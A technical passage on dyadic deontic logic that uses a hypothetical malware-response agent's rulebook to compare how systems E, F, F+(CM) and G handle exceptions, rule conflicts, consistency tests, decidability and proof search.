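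To stay within E, a developer can write the exception into the trigger by replacing R1 with O(¬u/¬m), which means that if no malware is spreading, the agent must not delete files without approval. O(¬m) then no longer follows from this rule and R4, and a deletion during an outbreak does not count as a violation, because the trigger is false. But the developer must revise the rule whenever someone adds an exception, and O(¬u) no longer follows, so the rules contain no unconditional prohibition for an agent that does not know whether malware is spreading.

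The "deliberative obligation" of Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent leaves R1 unchanged. A plain duty holds unless the known facts trigger a contrary permission. In F and G, R4 supplies this permission through D\*, but in E the developer has to add it by hand. The definition also handles chains, in which a third, more specific rule overrides the exception and restores the original duty. It applies only while it is still open whether the action will occur. It can therefore guide the agent beforehand, but an auditor cannot use it to judge a deletion once the log shows that the agent has deleted the files.

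### Two rankings

In April 2026 Parent answered Horty with a semantics that ranks worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. The developer supplies a finite list of duties and a finite list of normality conditionals, which have the form A ⇒ B and mean "if A, then normally B". Together, the lists determine both rankings. The agent's duties are R1, R2 and R4, and the only normality conditional is ⊤ ⇒ ¬m, which means that normally no malware is spreading.

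Specificity comes in through a definition of overriding. A duty O(D/C) overrides a duty O(B/A) if three conditions hold:

1. D and B cannot both be true, given what the developer has recorded with □.
2. C logically entails A, but A does not entail C.
3. B and C are logically compatible.

Tan and van der Torre proposed the third condition, which keeps contrary-to-duty rules from counting as exceptions. R4 overrides R1, because the agent can leave the files alone while malware is spreading. The rule about recoverable deletion meets the other two conditions but not this one, because its trigger, u, contradicts ¬u.

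A world *violates* a listed duty if the duty's trigger is true there, the required thing is false, and no overriding duty has a true trigger there. World A is at least as good as world B if B violates every duty that A violates. This ranking method comes from work by James Delgrande. The table applies it to the agent, assuming that all combinations of m, u and r are possible.

| World | Normal | Duties violated |
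|---|---|---|
| no malware, no deletion | yes | none |
| no malware, deletion, report | yes | R1 |
| no malware, deletion, no report | yes | R1, R2 |
| malware, deletion, report | no | none |
| malware, deletion, no report | no | R2 |
| malware, no deletion | no | R4 |

With one normality conditional, the ranking by normality has only two levels. A longer list needs a rule for exceptions among the conditionals, which Parent takes from Daniel Lehmann. Suppose the developer adds "if the scanner raises an alarm, malware is normally spreading". The two conditionals together entail that there is no alarm if both are read as plain "ifs". The alarm conditional therefore counts as more specific, and a world that falsifies it is less normal than a world that falsifies only the general one. So an alarm without malware is less normal than an alarm with malware.

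Lehmann's method would not work for the duties. It would count R1 as violated in every world with a deletion, so an outbreak would always be worse than a quiet day, and O(¬m) would hold again.

The truth condition for duties uses both rankings. O(B/A) is true if, among the most normal worlds where A and B hold, there is at least one that meets the following test: none of the most normal worlds where A holds and B fails is at least as good. For the agent this gives:

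- **O(¬u) is true.** The most normal worlds with a deletion have no malware and violate R1, while the normal worlds without a deletion violate nothing.
- **O(r/u) is true.** Among the normal worlds with a deletion, the one with a report violates only R1, and the other violates R2 as well.
- **O(u/m) is true and O(¬u/m) is false.** With malware, a reported deletion violates nothing, and leaving the files alone violates R4.
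- **O(r/m) is true.** The duty to report now covers deletions during an outbreak, which it did not in E.
- **O(¬m) is false.** The world with malware and a reported deletion is as good as any world without malware.

R1 also carries over to Tuesdays. The day affects neither ranking, so the comparison for O(¬u/t) comes out like the one for O(¬u).

O(¬u) holds because we compare only the most normal worlds. Without this restriction, we would have to compare the worlds without a deletion with the blameless deletion during an outbreak, and R1 would be false. The general rule disappears in this way in Delgrande's own account, which Parent calls the drowning effect. The effect matters for checking compliance because a program cannot look for violations of a rule that does not hold in the model.

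Parent proves general versions of these results. If no listed duty overrides O(B/A), and A, B and C are jointly possible, then O(B/A ∧ C) follows. An overridden duty still follows if the list includes the statement that the overriding duty's trigger is normally false, if complying with the overridden duty is possible, and if that duty is not already met in all of the most normal worlds. Adding a rule can also cancel a conclusion. For example, O(¬u/m) follows from R1 alone, but no longer follows when R4 is added.

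### What the second ranking leaves open

The formula O(¬u) ∧ u remains true when the agent deletes files because of malware, since O(¬u) holds throughout the model. The list of violated duties at each world distinguishes a justified deletion from a violation, so a program for auditors would have to read that list and ignore the formula. The new semantics also doesn't provide the provisional detachment that Prakken and Sergot asked for. Even when m is true, O(u) is false, and the agent has to look up its duties under the trigger m.

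More strangely, the definitions also make O(m/u) true, which means that if the agent deletes files without approval, malware ought to be spreading. The truth condition compares unapproved deletions during an outbreak, which can be blameless, with those in normal circumstances, which always violate R1. A charitable reader could take the formula to mean that unapproved deletions belong in outbreaks. But a program that lists the agent's duties after an unapproved deletion would include the spread of malware.

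Specificity depends on how the developer writes the triggers. Suppose w stands for "ransomware is spreading", the developer has recorded □(w → m), and a new rule, O(¬u/w), forbids deletion in that case to preserve evidence. The new rule should override R4 but does not, because the second condition requires entailment by propositional logic alone, without using □ formulas. The developer has to write the trigger as m ∧ w instead. Where triggers only overlap, neither rule overrides the other, and the developer needs either a test for conflicts or a logic with explicit priorities.

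Besides marking exceptions, the normality conditionals can help detect indirect discrimination. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent apply a simpler, earlier version of the semantics to a case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2019. Germany planned to charge for motorway use and to give owners of cars registered in Germany a tax benefit of the same amount. The logicians simplify this to a duty to pay and a permission not to pay for cars registered in Germany, and add that most people with such cars are German and most other people are not. It follows that non-German users must pay and German users need not, although neither rule mentions nationality. The court regarded this as indirect discrimination. A developer could use the same method to look for groups of users whom a neutral-looking rule disadvantages.

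Nobody has fully worked out how much computation all this takes. Parent's one complexity result covers a simpler case, without normality conditionals and with Hansson's truth condition. He translates this case into constrained input/output logic, an established method that works on the rules directly. The translation first adds a condition to each trigger, namely that no overriding rule applies. R1 then becomes "if no malware is spreading, the agent must not delete files without approval", as in the workaround for E. One then keeps as many rules as possible without contradicting the given situation, and accepts whatever follows from every such maximal selection.

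Parent infers from this translation that entailment lies in the class Π₂ᵖ. A "no" answer still has a short certificate, but checking it may require solving problems as hard as propositional satisfiability. For E, where deciding validity is coNP-complete, a program can check the certificate quickly. The bound does not extend to the version with two rankings, for which the translation works in only one direction and only when there are no normality conditionals. To allow conflicting duties, that version also drops E's principle that two duties under one trigger combine into one. It is therefore not simply E with additions, and the decision procedures for E do not carry over to it. Parent lists automating this version in Isabelle/HOL as an open problem.

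## What counts as a conflict between rules, and which test finds it?

The prohibited exception makes a program report a conflict between compatible rules. E also misses conflicts, because its consistency check passes rules that directly oppose each other. Before we can tell which tests do better, we need to define a conflict.

Two rules, O(B/A) and O(D/C), *conflict* if, when both their triggers are true, the agent can comply with either rule but not with both. Formally, given what the developer has recorded with □, A ∧ C ∧ B and A ∧ C ∧ D are each possible, but A ∧ C ∧ B ∧ D is not. R1 and R2 do not conflict, because when an agent deletes files without approval, both rules apply but the agent can no longer comply with R1. R1 and R4 do conflict, because an agent facing malware could either leave the files alone or delete them. Warnings are useful for conflicts that the rulebook leaves open,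 but this one needs no warning because the developer wrote R4 to settle it.

Two duties can conflict without contradicting each other. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) gives the example of someone who has promised Jones to meet him now and has promised another friend not to. Both duties exist, although the person cannot fulfil both. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) likewise treats a duty and its opposite as "conflicting, rather than contradictory". A consistency check detects only contradictions, so it finds a conflict only if the logic turns it into a contradiction, which E hardly ever does.

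### A check that almost every rulebook passes

Take a rulebook that contains duties, facts, and sentences with □ or ◇, but no permissions and no denials that something is obligatory. In E, such a rulebook is consistent whenever its facts and its □ and ◇ sentences are consistent. The duties make no difference. To prove this, we build a model without any best worlds:

1. The facts and the □ and ◇ sentences are consistent, so some set of worlds makes them true. Ignore any ranking of these worlds.
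2. Replace each world with three copies, in which the same letters are true.
3. Rank the copies in a circle: copy 1 is better than copy 2, copy 2 is better than copy 3, and copy 3 is better than copy 1. Leave copies of different worlds incomparable.
4. A sentence without O has the same truth value at the copies as at the original world, so the facts and the □ and ◇ sentences are still true.
5. Wherever a trigger A is true, it is also true at a better copy. So best(A) is empty.
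6. With best(A) empty, O(B/A) holds for every A and every B.

Triggers that contain O cause no problem, because a duty holds at all worlds of a model or at none. We need three copies if we define "better" in terms of "at least as good", because two worlds then cannot each be better than the other. Rozplokhas uses a loop of three copies for the same reason when he builds small countermodels for E.

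A developer could therefore write that the agent must delete every file, must delete no file, must always report and must never report, and the rules would still pass the check. For the same reason, R1 to R3 were certain to be consistent in E. The earlier two-world model was informative only because it also meets the conditions of G.

The circular model makes every permission false, so in E no permission follows from duties and facts. For example, the permission to report a deletion, P(r/u), does not follow from R2, even if we add that a deletion is possible.

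The check can find a conflict between a prohibition and a permission that the developer has written down, because P(r/u) contradicts O(¬r/u) by definition in all four systems. A permission P(B/A) also requires at least one best A-world, which rules out the circular model. But it rules it out only for the trigger A, and a rulebook that consists mostly of prohibitions may have few permissions.

### Opposite duties under one trigger

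Suppose a second team at the company wants only humans to write up incidents, and adds the rule that after an unapproved deletion the agent must not file a report: O(¬r/u). This is the opposite of R2 under the same trigger. The two rules are consistent in E, but together they make everything obligatory given u. Here C stands for any sentence:

1. O(r/u) (R2)
2. O(¬r/u) (the new rule)
3. O(r → (¬r → C)/u), by O-Nec, because a tautology is settled
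4. O(¬r → C/u), from 1 and 3 by COK
5. O(C/u), from 2 and 4 by COK

This deontic explosion also produces duties without a trigger. If C is a contradiction, ⊥, line 5 becomes O(⊥/u). Ext and Sh turn this into O(u → ⊥), which is equivalent to O(¬u). So two badly written rules about reporting forbid unapproved deletion, even in a rulebook without R1.

In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) traces explosion to two principles, aggregation and inheritance. Aggregation combines two duties into one, so O(r) and O(¬r) yield O(r ∧ ¬r). Inheritance makes whatever follows from a duty obligatory too, and everything follows from r ∧ ¬r, so everything becomes obligatory. This happens even without the principle that conflicts are impossible. To allow conflicts without explosion, a logic must weaken one of the two principles or stop everything from following from a contradiction.

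Goble's own logic, P, gives up aggregation. In P, a duty O(A) is true if A is true in some world and in every world at least as good. Suppose there are two incomparable worlds, one with a report and one without. The first makes O(r) true and the second makes O(¬r) true, but O(r ∧ ¬r) is false because r ∧ ¬r is true in no world. The conflict therefore doesn't make unrelated acts obligatory. The drawback is that a duty to report and a duty to stop deleting no longer imply a duty to do both.

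Such a logic helps an agent carry on despite a conflict, but its consistency check is no better at finding one. For any list of duties without triggers, we can include one world for each duty in which the agent fulfils it, and leave these worlds incomparable. Every duty on the list is then true, provided that none is impossible by itself. To find a conflict in P, a program has to check whether two opposite duties both follow.

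In F, axiom D\* excludes opposite duties under one trigger, but only "for possible antecedents", as Parent points out in the 2021 survey. Unless the developer records that the agent can delete files without approval (◇u), the two rules are consistent in F and entail □¬u. The rulebook then "proves" that the agent never deletes files without approval, as in the first translation of Chisholm's sentences. Adding ◇u makes the rules inconsistent in F, and so also in F+(CM) and G.

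In E, adding ◇u is not enough, because the circular model can contain deletions. The developer has to add ¬O(⊥/u), which means at least one world is best among those with an unapproved deletion. The two rules entail O(⊥/u), so this addition makes the set inconsistent. Parent shows that ◇u and ¬O(⊥/u) are equivalent in F and stronger systems, so the distinction matters only in E.

O(⊥/u) shows that something is wrong under the trigger u, but it doesn't distinguish a conflict between rules from a single rule that demands something impossible. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* avoids this by attaching a reason to each duty, so that two incompatible duties do not merge into one impossible duty. The reasons can also have priorities. In E, a developer who finds O(⊥/u) has to look separately for the rules that cause it.

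It is safer to add ◇A for each trigger A in the rulebook, and to check these sentences against the □ sentences first, than to assume once and for all that every trigger is possible. A rule whose trigger fails this check can never apply. Two of Hansson's original systems come close to the general assumption. Parent reports that they contain a rule, absent from F and G, that makes P(⊤/A) a theorem whenever A is not refutable, so there is a best A-world. In those systems, opposite duties under one such trigger are inconsistent without any added premise. Parent also considers "replete" models, a notion he takes from Goble, in which every propositionally consistent formula is true at some world. These models can't include facts about what words mean. For example, d ∧ ¬u is propositionally consistent, so every replete model has a world where the agent recoverably deletes files without approval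 but does not delete files without approval, which makes □(d → u) false.

### Three rules in a circle

For opposite duties under one trigger, ◇u in F and ¬O(⊥/u) in E do the same work. They come apart when more rules are involved. Suppose the agent can delete an infected file, quarantine it or encrypt it, and can do only one of these. Three people each write a rule:

- If the agent deletes or quarantines the file, it must quarantine it.
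- If it quarantines or encrypts the file, it must encrypt it.
- If it encrypts or deletes the file, it must delete it.

Whatever the agent does with the file, it breaks one of the rules. Yet each rule makes sense if its author had only two options in mind.

If all three triggers are possible, the rules are inconsistent in F. F requires a best world among those where the agent deletes, quarantines or encrypts the file. Suppose the agent deletes the file in that world. No world with a deletion or a quarantine is better, so it is also one of the best worlds where the quarantine rule's trigger holds, and the rule implies that the agent quarantines the file there. But the agent can do only one of the three. The same argument rules out a best world where the agent quarantines or encrypts the file.

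In E the rules remain consistent even if we require a best world for each trigger. An example with three worlds, one for each option, shows this. Quarantine is better than deletion, encryption is better than quarantine, and deletion is better than encryption. For the trigger "deletes or quarantines", the quarantine world is best, and each of the other two triggers also has a best world. To find the problem in E, the developer would have to require a best world for "deletes, quarantines or encrypts", which is not the trigger of any rule.

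Such circles can arise even when rules are written carefully. In Condorcet's voting paradox, one majority prefers the first option to the second, another prefers the second to the third, and yet another prefers the third to the first. Parent notes that people often cite this paradox to show that circular rankings are plausible. A committee that decides each rule by majority vote could produce the three rules above even if every member has a consistent ranking.

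### Triggers that overlap

Most rules that get in each other's way do not have the same trigger. Let p stand for "a report would expose personal data". The developer adds:

- **R5.** If a report would expose personal data, the agent must not file one: O(¬r/p).

Now suppose the agent deletes customer records without approval, and a report would have to list them. R2 requires a report and R5 forbids it. The agent can comply with either rule but not both, so the rules conflict, and nothing in the rulebook settles the conflict.

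A consistency check does not find the conflict between R2 and R5 in any of the four systems. R2, R5 and ◇(u ∧ p) are all true in a model where the worlds that trigger both rules are worse than those that trigger only one, and such a model can meet the conditions of G. R2 concerns the best worlds with a deletion, and R5 concerns the best worlds where a report would expose personal data. If none of these best worlds triggers both rules, neither O(r/u ∧ p) nor O(¬r/u ∧ p) follows, so the agent gets no instruction from the logic when both rules apply.

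Because E allows exceptions, it leaves open whether R5 is an exception to R2, R2 is an exception to R5, or neither. A logic that carried rules over to more specific cases would find the conflict at once, but it would also find one between R1 and R4.

The detached ought handles this case better. If we add the facts u and p and record that the agent can still report or refrain, O\*[u] r and O\*[p] ¬r both follow. The "deliberative obligation" gives the same result, because neither trigger is more specific than the other. In *Deontic Explanations*, Ciabattoni and colleagues compare this to a "credulous" treatment of unresolved conflicts, in which each of the opposing duties counts. A "skeptical" treatment would keep only their disjunction, which here is the empty duty to report or not to report.

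But their definition becomes skeptical in E when the two duties have the same trigger, and the agent then has neither duty. A program that relied on deliberative obligations would therefore report the conflict between R2 and R5 but miss the more obvious conflict between O(r/u) and O(¬r/u). It would also need particular facts as input, so somebody would have to think of the situation first.

### Supplying the missing permissions

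Another approach is to add premises that make R2 and R5 apply in the overlap. Parent calls this the "enthymematic" treatment, after the term for an argument with an unstated premise. When a duty seems to carry over to a narrower trigger, the treatment attributes this to a hidden premise, usually a permission. For R2 and R5 the premises are P(p/u) and P(u/p). P(p/u) means that in at least one of the best worlds with an unapproved deletion, a report would expose personal data. P(u/p) swaps the two conditions.

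With both permissions, the rules are inconsistent in G:

1. O(r/u) (R2)
2. O(¬r/p) (R5)
3. P(p/u) (premise)
4. P(u/p) (premise)
5. O(r/u ∧ p), from 1 and 3 by RM
6. O(¬r/u ∧ p), from 2 and 4 by RM and Ext
7. ◇(u ∧ p), from 3, because a best u-world where p is true is a world where both are true
8. P(r/u ∧ p), from 5 and 7 by D\*
9. Contradiction, from 6 and 8

We can also see this from the ranking. Suppose p is true in one of the best u-worlds and u is true in one of the best p-worlds. Both worlds satisfy both triggers, so neither can be better than the other, and in G they must tie. Each is then among the best worlds for both triggers, so R2 requires a report in both worlds while R5 forbids it.

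The argument needs the tie. In F+(CM) worlds can be incomparable, and the same four sentences are consistent. The following model makes all of them true:

| World | Unapproved deletion (u) | Report would expose data (p) | Report (r) | World that is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | yes | yes | yes | y |
| y | no | yes | no | none |
| z | yes | yes | no | v |
| v | yes | no | yes | none |

The best u-worlds are x and v. World z is excluded because v is better, but x is included because y, the only world better than x, contains no deletion. The agent reports in both x and v, so R2 holds, and p is true at x, so P(p/u) holds. The best p-worlds are y and z. World x is excluded because y is better, but z is included because p is false at v, the world better than z. The agent files no report in y or z, so R5 holds, and u is true at z, so P(u/p) holds.

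When both triggers are true, x and z are the only candidates. They are incomparable, so both are best. The agent reports in one but not in the other, so neither duty holds in this case. The ranking has no chains of better worlds, so it is transitive, and Rozplokhas proves that a finite model with a transitive ranking is also smooth. The model therefore meets the conditions of F+(CM), F and E. Axiom CM would extend R2 and R5 to cases where both triggers are true, but only with the further premises O(p/u) and O(u/p). Those premises would require that in all the best deletions, a report exposes personal data, which no developer would want to assume.

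Permissions separate the three stronger systems here. Without permissions or denied duties, a rulebook is consistent in F exactly when it is consistent in G. We can show this by adapting a construction by Rozplokhas. We start with a model that meets the conditions of F and choose a best world among those where at least one trigger is true. We put that world at the top of a new ranking and cross off the triggers that are true there. We then repeat this with the remaining triggers, putting each new world below the last. When no possible trigger remains, we put all other worlds at the bottom, tied. For each trigger, the highest world where it is true was already one of the best such worlds in the old model, so every duty still holds. The new ranking is total and transitive, as G requires.

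Sometimes the permissions are already part of the rules. Ciabattoni and colleagues give an example adapted from motor vehicle law. In poor visibility, a driver must use low-beam headlights, fog lights or both, and any of these choices is allowed. In a tunnel, only the low beams are allowed, even in poor visibility. Suppose a driver is in a tunnel in poor visibility and the low beams do not work. Because driving with fog lights alone is permitted in poor visibility, under RM the duty to use one kind of light still holds when the low beams are off. The driver must therefore use fog lights, which the tunnel rule forbids. This conflict appears in G but not in F.

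The permissions are harder to justify for R2 and R5. It sounds odd to say that, given an unapproved deletion, it is permitted that a report would expose personal data, since this isn't something the agent does. The developer has to judge whether unapproved deletions whose reports would expose personal data can be as good as the best of the other unapproved deletions. If deleting customer records is always worse than deleting temporary files, P(p/u) is false, but the agent still needs to know whether to report.

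The method also raises false alarms. For R1 and R4, the corresponding permission is P(m), that malware may spread. Adding it makes the rules inconsistent even in E, which is the prohibited exception again. So the method cannot distinguish an open conflict from an exception the developer intended. It also depends on G's disputed assumption of a total ranking. An inconsistency in G is a reason to recheck two rules, but it does not prove they are in open conflict.

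### Which tests to run

Three tests find more than a bare consistency check. None of them is enough alone.

The first test assumes that every trigger is possible. For each rule O(B/A), the developer adds ◇A and checks the whole rulebook for consistency in F. This finds opposite duties under one trigger, larger groups of duties under one trigger that conflict only when all are taken together, and circles of rules. It misses conflicts between rules whose triggers overlap, because a ranking can put the cases where both triggers hold below all others. Adding ◇(u ∧ p) doesn't help, as R2 and R5 show.

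A developer who works in E should instead add ¬O(⊥/A) for each trigger A, which requires A to have at least one best world. For rules without a trigger, the formula is ¬O(⊥/⊤), which would have exposed the problem in the data-protection case. This test finds any group of duties under one trigger that nobody can fulfil together. It misses conflicts between rules whose triggers overlap, as well as the circle of three rules, because it guarantees a best world only for the triggers on the list.

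Overlaps need a query for each pair of rules whose triggers can coincide. A program first applies the definition of a conflict, using only the letters and the □ sentences. This leaves out pairs like R1 and R2, where one rule applies because the agent has broken the other. For each remaining pair, the program asks whether O(B/A ∧ C) and O(D/A ∧ C) follow from the rulebook:

- If exactly one follows, the rulebook settles the case. For R1 and R4, the shared situation is m, and only O(u/m) follows.
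- If neither follows, the conflict is open, as with R2 and R5.
- If both follow, everything is obligatory when the two triggers coincide.

A rulebook with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs. The queries miss problems that involve three or more rules at once. The table compares the tests on five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Bare check in E | Non-empty best sets in E | Possible triggers in F | Pair queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
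| Opposite duties under one trigger | missed | found | found | found |
| Three rules in a circle | missed | missed | found | missed |
| Two overlapping triggers (R2 and R5) | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Three overlapping triggers, with duties that are impossible only together | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| A narrow rule that contradicts a general one by mistake | missed | missed | missed | missed |

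Suppose three rules have overlapping triggers. After an unapproved deletion, the agent must either report it or notify the files' owner. R5 forbids the report if it would expose personal data, and another rule forbids notifying an owner who is on leave. When all three triggers are true, the agent can comply with any two of these rules but not all three. Queries about triples would find this conflict, but 100 rules have 161,700 triples.

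A mistaken narrow rule is harder to find because it has the same form as an exception. Suppose one team writes R1 and another team, unaware of R1, writes that the agent must delete log files at the end of each month without asking. The pair query treats the narrower rule as taking precedence, just as it does for R4. The prohibited exception, a problem elsewhere, is useful here because R1 and the new rule together entail that it ought not to be the end of the month. A program can list every trigger A for which O(¬A) follows. The developer would expect u on that list, because R1 forbids it. An entry like "it is the end of the month" points to a narrow rule that conflicts with a general one, and the developer can then decide whether it was meant as an exception.

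All these tests also depend on what the developer has recorded with □. If one rule requires a report within an hour and another forbids network access during an outbreak, the two conflict only if filing a report needs the network. Unless the developer has recorded that fact, the tests won't find the conflict in any of the four systems.

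## Why can a computer always decide questions in system E, and at what cost?

For a rulebook with 100 rules, the pair queries alone can number 9,900, two for each pair. Answering each query means deciding whether a duty follows from the rules, or equivalently, whether the long formula "if all these rules hold, so does this duty" is a theorem of E. A program could derive theorems from the axioms one by one until it reaches this formula, but if the duty does not follow, it will never stop. It could also search for a countermodel, but there are infinitely many models, and some have infinitely many worlds.

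A logic is decidable if some procedure always ends with the correct answer. E is decidable because every formula that is not a theorem has a finite countermodel. The amount of work depends largely on how small that countermodel can be.

### Merging worlds that look alike

In the 2021 survey, Parent proves that E, F, F+(CM) and G are all decidable. He replaces the ranking with a selection function f, which assigns a set of worlds f(A) to each formula A. We can think of f(A) as the best A-worlds, and O(B/A) is true if B is true at all of them. For E, the function has to meet three conditions:

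- If A and B are true at the same worlds, f(A) and f(B) are the same set.
- Every world in f(A) is an A-world.
- If a world in f(A) is also a B-world, it belongs to f(A ∧ B).

F adds the condition that f(A) is not empty if A is true somewhere. F+(CM) and G add conditions that correspond to their axioms.

Suppose a formula with n subformulas is false somewhere in such a model, which may be infinite. We merge all worlds that agree on every subformula. Each subformula is either true or false, so at most 2ⁿ worlds remain. A merged world belongs to the new f(A) if at least one of the worlds merged into it belonged to the old f(A). (Åqvist's original definition used only one of them, and Carmo showed that the result could depend on which one.) The conditions on f carry over to the smaller model, and the formula is still false there. A program can therefore alternate between searching for a proof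 of the formula and searching for a finite model in which it is false, and one of these searches must succeed.

This shows that system E is decidable, but the bound is too large to be useful. A rulebook with 20 rules can easily have 60 subformulas, which gives a bound of 2⁶⁰ worlds, more than a billion billion. Parent also left open whether there is always a finite model with a ranking rather than a selection function.

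### Smaller models for related logics

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. Work is considered manageable if it is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Three classes matter here:

- NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Propositional satisfiability is one of them, and the certificate is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true.
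- coNP contains the problems where every "no" answer has such a certificate. An example is whether a propositional formula is a tautology, because an assignment that makes it false proves that it is not.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both NP and coNP.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem complete for one of these three classes.

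Conditional logics, which formalise sentences like "if it rained, the match would be cancelled", have much in common with Åqvist's systems. Friedman and Halpern showed in *On the Complexity of Conditional Logics* (1994) that satisfiability in such logics is generally PSPACE-complete if conditionals can be nested to any depth, and NP-complete if the depth is limited. It is also NP-complete without a depth limit if the same conditionals are true in all worlds. Axiom Abs requires the same of duties, and Rozplokhas notes that Friedman and Halpern's results cover F+(CM) and G. For plain lists of conditionals, Lehmann and Magidor had already proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992) that entailment is in coNP. Their countermodels are single finite chains of worlds.

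These methods do not extend to E or F. Friedman and Halpern's method for F+(CM) extends the ranking to a linear order and then, for each conditional that must be true, picks the highest world where its trigger holds. The resulting small model is finite and transitive, so axiom CM is true in it. But CM is not a theorem of E or F, and this method cannot build a countermodel to it.

### Describing worlds until nothing is missing

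Ciabattoni and colleagues' procedure for E uses sequents, which have the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas. During a search for a countermodel, a sequent partly describes a world in which the formulas in Γ are true and those in Δ are false. A hypersequent consists of several sequents, called its components, and describes several worlds at once.

The method also needs to express that a world is among the best, so Ciabattoni and colleagues introduce an auxiliary operator, Bet. Bet A is true at a world if A is true at every better world. A world is therefore one of the best A-worlds exactly when A and Bet ¬A are both true there. Bet appears only in the calculation, never in the rules a developer writes, because it is not part of the language of E.

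Ciabattoni and colleagues give two sets of inference rules, or calculi. The first, HE, resembles ordinary proof systems. Its completeness proof at first relies on a rule called cut, which lets a proof use a lemma and then discard it. A program searching for a proof would have to guess each lemma from infinitely many formulas. They therefore prove that every use of cut can be eliminated. A proof without cut contains only subformulas of the formula being proved, sometimes negated and with Bet in front.

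HE still does not specify when a program should give up searching for a proof, but the second calculus, HE+, does. Its rules never delete anything, so a program can apply them in any order without losing information. The table presents the rules for the special operators as instructions for describing a countermodel.

| Formula in a component | What the program adds |
|---|---|
| □A on the left | A on the left of every component |
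| □A on the right | a new component with A on the right |
| O(B/A) on the left | in every component, one of three things: A on the right, Bet ¬A on the right, or B on the left |
| O(B/A) on the right | a new component with A and Bet ¬A on the left and B on the right |
| Bet A on the right | a new component with A on the right; if Bet C is on the left of the old component, C goes on the left of the new one |

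The third row applies the truth condition for duties. If O(B/A) is true, then at every world, either A is false, or some better world is also an A-world, or B is true. The program has to try all three options, so the search branches. The fourth row describes a best A-world where B is false, which violates the truth condition. The last row adds a better world and passes on to it what the old component requires of all better worlds.

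The ordinary connectives have similar rules. For example, if A → B is on the left, the program puts either A on the right or B on the left. A branch closes when some component has the same letter on both sides, because no world fits that description. If every branch closes, the original formula has no countermodel and the search tree is a proof of it. Proving axiom Id takes one step, because O(u/u) on the right creates a component with u and Bet ¬u on the left and u on the right, which closes the branch.

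In a branch that stays open, the program eventually reaches a hypersequent that already contains everything the rules would add, which Ciabattoni and colleagues call saturated. It can then read off a countermodel. Each component becomes a world, and the letters on its left are the ones that are true there. World j is better than world i if two conditions hold:

- whenever Bet C is on the left of i, C is on the left of j;
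- for at least one formula C, Bet C is on the right of i and C is on the right of j.

The program always stops because it runs out of formulas and components to add. Let n be the length of the original formula. The components can contain only its subformulas and one formula Bet ¬A for each trigger A, so each component has at most about n different formulas. Three rules create new components. A subformula □A needs only one new component, even if it is on the right of several, and the same is true of O(B/A). A Bet formula may need more, but the left side of a component never contains more than one Bet formula, because only the fourth row puts one there and it starts a new component each time. The last row therefore applies at most once for each pair of Bet formulas, plus once for each Bet formula alone.

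The number of components is thus O(n²), that is, at most a constant times n². Each component contains O(n) formulas of length O(n), so the whole hypersequent has size O(n⁴). Every step adds something to it, so each branch has O(n⁴) steps.

### Gentle murder by calculation

Ciabattoni and colleagues test the method on the gentle murder. Let k stand for "you kill" and g for "you kill gently". To check that the sentences are consistent, the program puts them on the left and a contradiction, ⊥, on the right:

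O(¬k),  O(g/k),  □(g → k),  k  ⇒  ⊥

Since ⊥ is false everywhere, a countermodel is simply a model of the four sentences. One possible search runs as follows:

1. □(g → k) puts g → k on the left of component 1.
2. O(¬k), which is short for O(¬k/⊤), offers three options. A tautology cannot be false, and ¬k contradicts k, so the program has to put Bet ¬⊤ on the right. This means that some world is better than world 1.
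3. O(g/k) leaves two options, because k is true here. The program puts g on the left. (Putting Bet ¬k on the right would have led to a model with three worlds.)
4. Bet ¬⊤ on the right creates component 2, with ¬⊤ on the right and therefore ⊤ on the left. □(g → k) puts g → k there as well.
5. For O(¬k), the program puts ¬k on the left of component 2, so k goes on the right.
6. Because k is false in component 2, g → k puts g on the right. O(g/k) needs nothing more, since its trigger is false.

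Both components are now saturated:

| | Left (true) | Right (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | the four sentences, g → k, g | ⊥, Bet ¬⊤ |
| Component 2 | ⊤, g → k, ¬k | ¬⊤, k, g |

In world 1 you kill gently, and in world 2 you do not kill. World 2 is better because Bet ¬⊤ is on the right of component 1 and ¬⊤ is on the right of component 2. World 2 is the best world, so O(¬k) is true. World 1 is the only world with a killing, and that killing is gentle, so O(g/k) is true.

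The paradox was that the last three sentences seemed to imply a duty to kill. Consistency does not rule this out, as Ciabattoni and colleagues point out, because E, unlike F, allows O(k) and O(¬k) to be true together. They therefore run a second query:

O(g/k),  □(g → k),  k  ⇒  O(k)

O(k) on the right creates a component with ⊤ and Bet ¬⊤ on the left and k on the right, which describes a best world where you do not kill. Component 1 again receives g → k and g on the left. Component 2 receives g → k on the left and g on the right. Neither component has a Bet formula on the right, so neither world is better than the other. Both worlds are best overall, and you do not kill in world 2, so O(k) is false.

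The first model was enough to answer the second query too. Its best world has no killing, so O(k) is false, while the other three sentences are true at world 1. A program that keeps its models can therefore test new queries on them before starting another search.

### Rebuilding a model from a few of its worlds

Rozplokhas uses a different method, which works for all four systems. He starts from any countermodel to a formula, however large, and builds a small one from it. The small model consists of selected worlds from the old one, possibly with several copies of each, under a new ranking. The same letters are true in each new world as in the old world it comes from, which is called its prototype.

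The new ranking may differ greatly from the old one. It only has to make the same duties in the formula true and the same duties false, and likewise for the □ sentences. Call the formula φ. Four conditions are enough to make the new model a countermodel to φ:

1. φ is false at the prototype of some new world.
2. If φ contains a sentence □C that is false in the old model, C is false at the prototype of some new world.
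3. If φ contains a duty O(B/A) that is false in the old model, some new world has as its prototype a best A-world where B is false. Every world above it in the new ranking has a prototype that was better than its own prototype in the old one.
4. If φ contains a duty O(B/A) that is true in the old model, and some A-world was better than the prototype of a new world, then some A-world is also better than the new world.

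When O(B/A) is false, the third condition keeps a world that violates it among the best A-worlds, so the duty stays false. The fourth condition prevents a true duty from becoming false. Without it, a selection of worlds might leave out the good A-worlds, and a bad one could then become one of the best.

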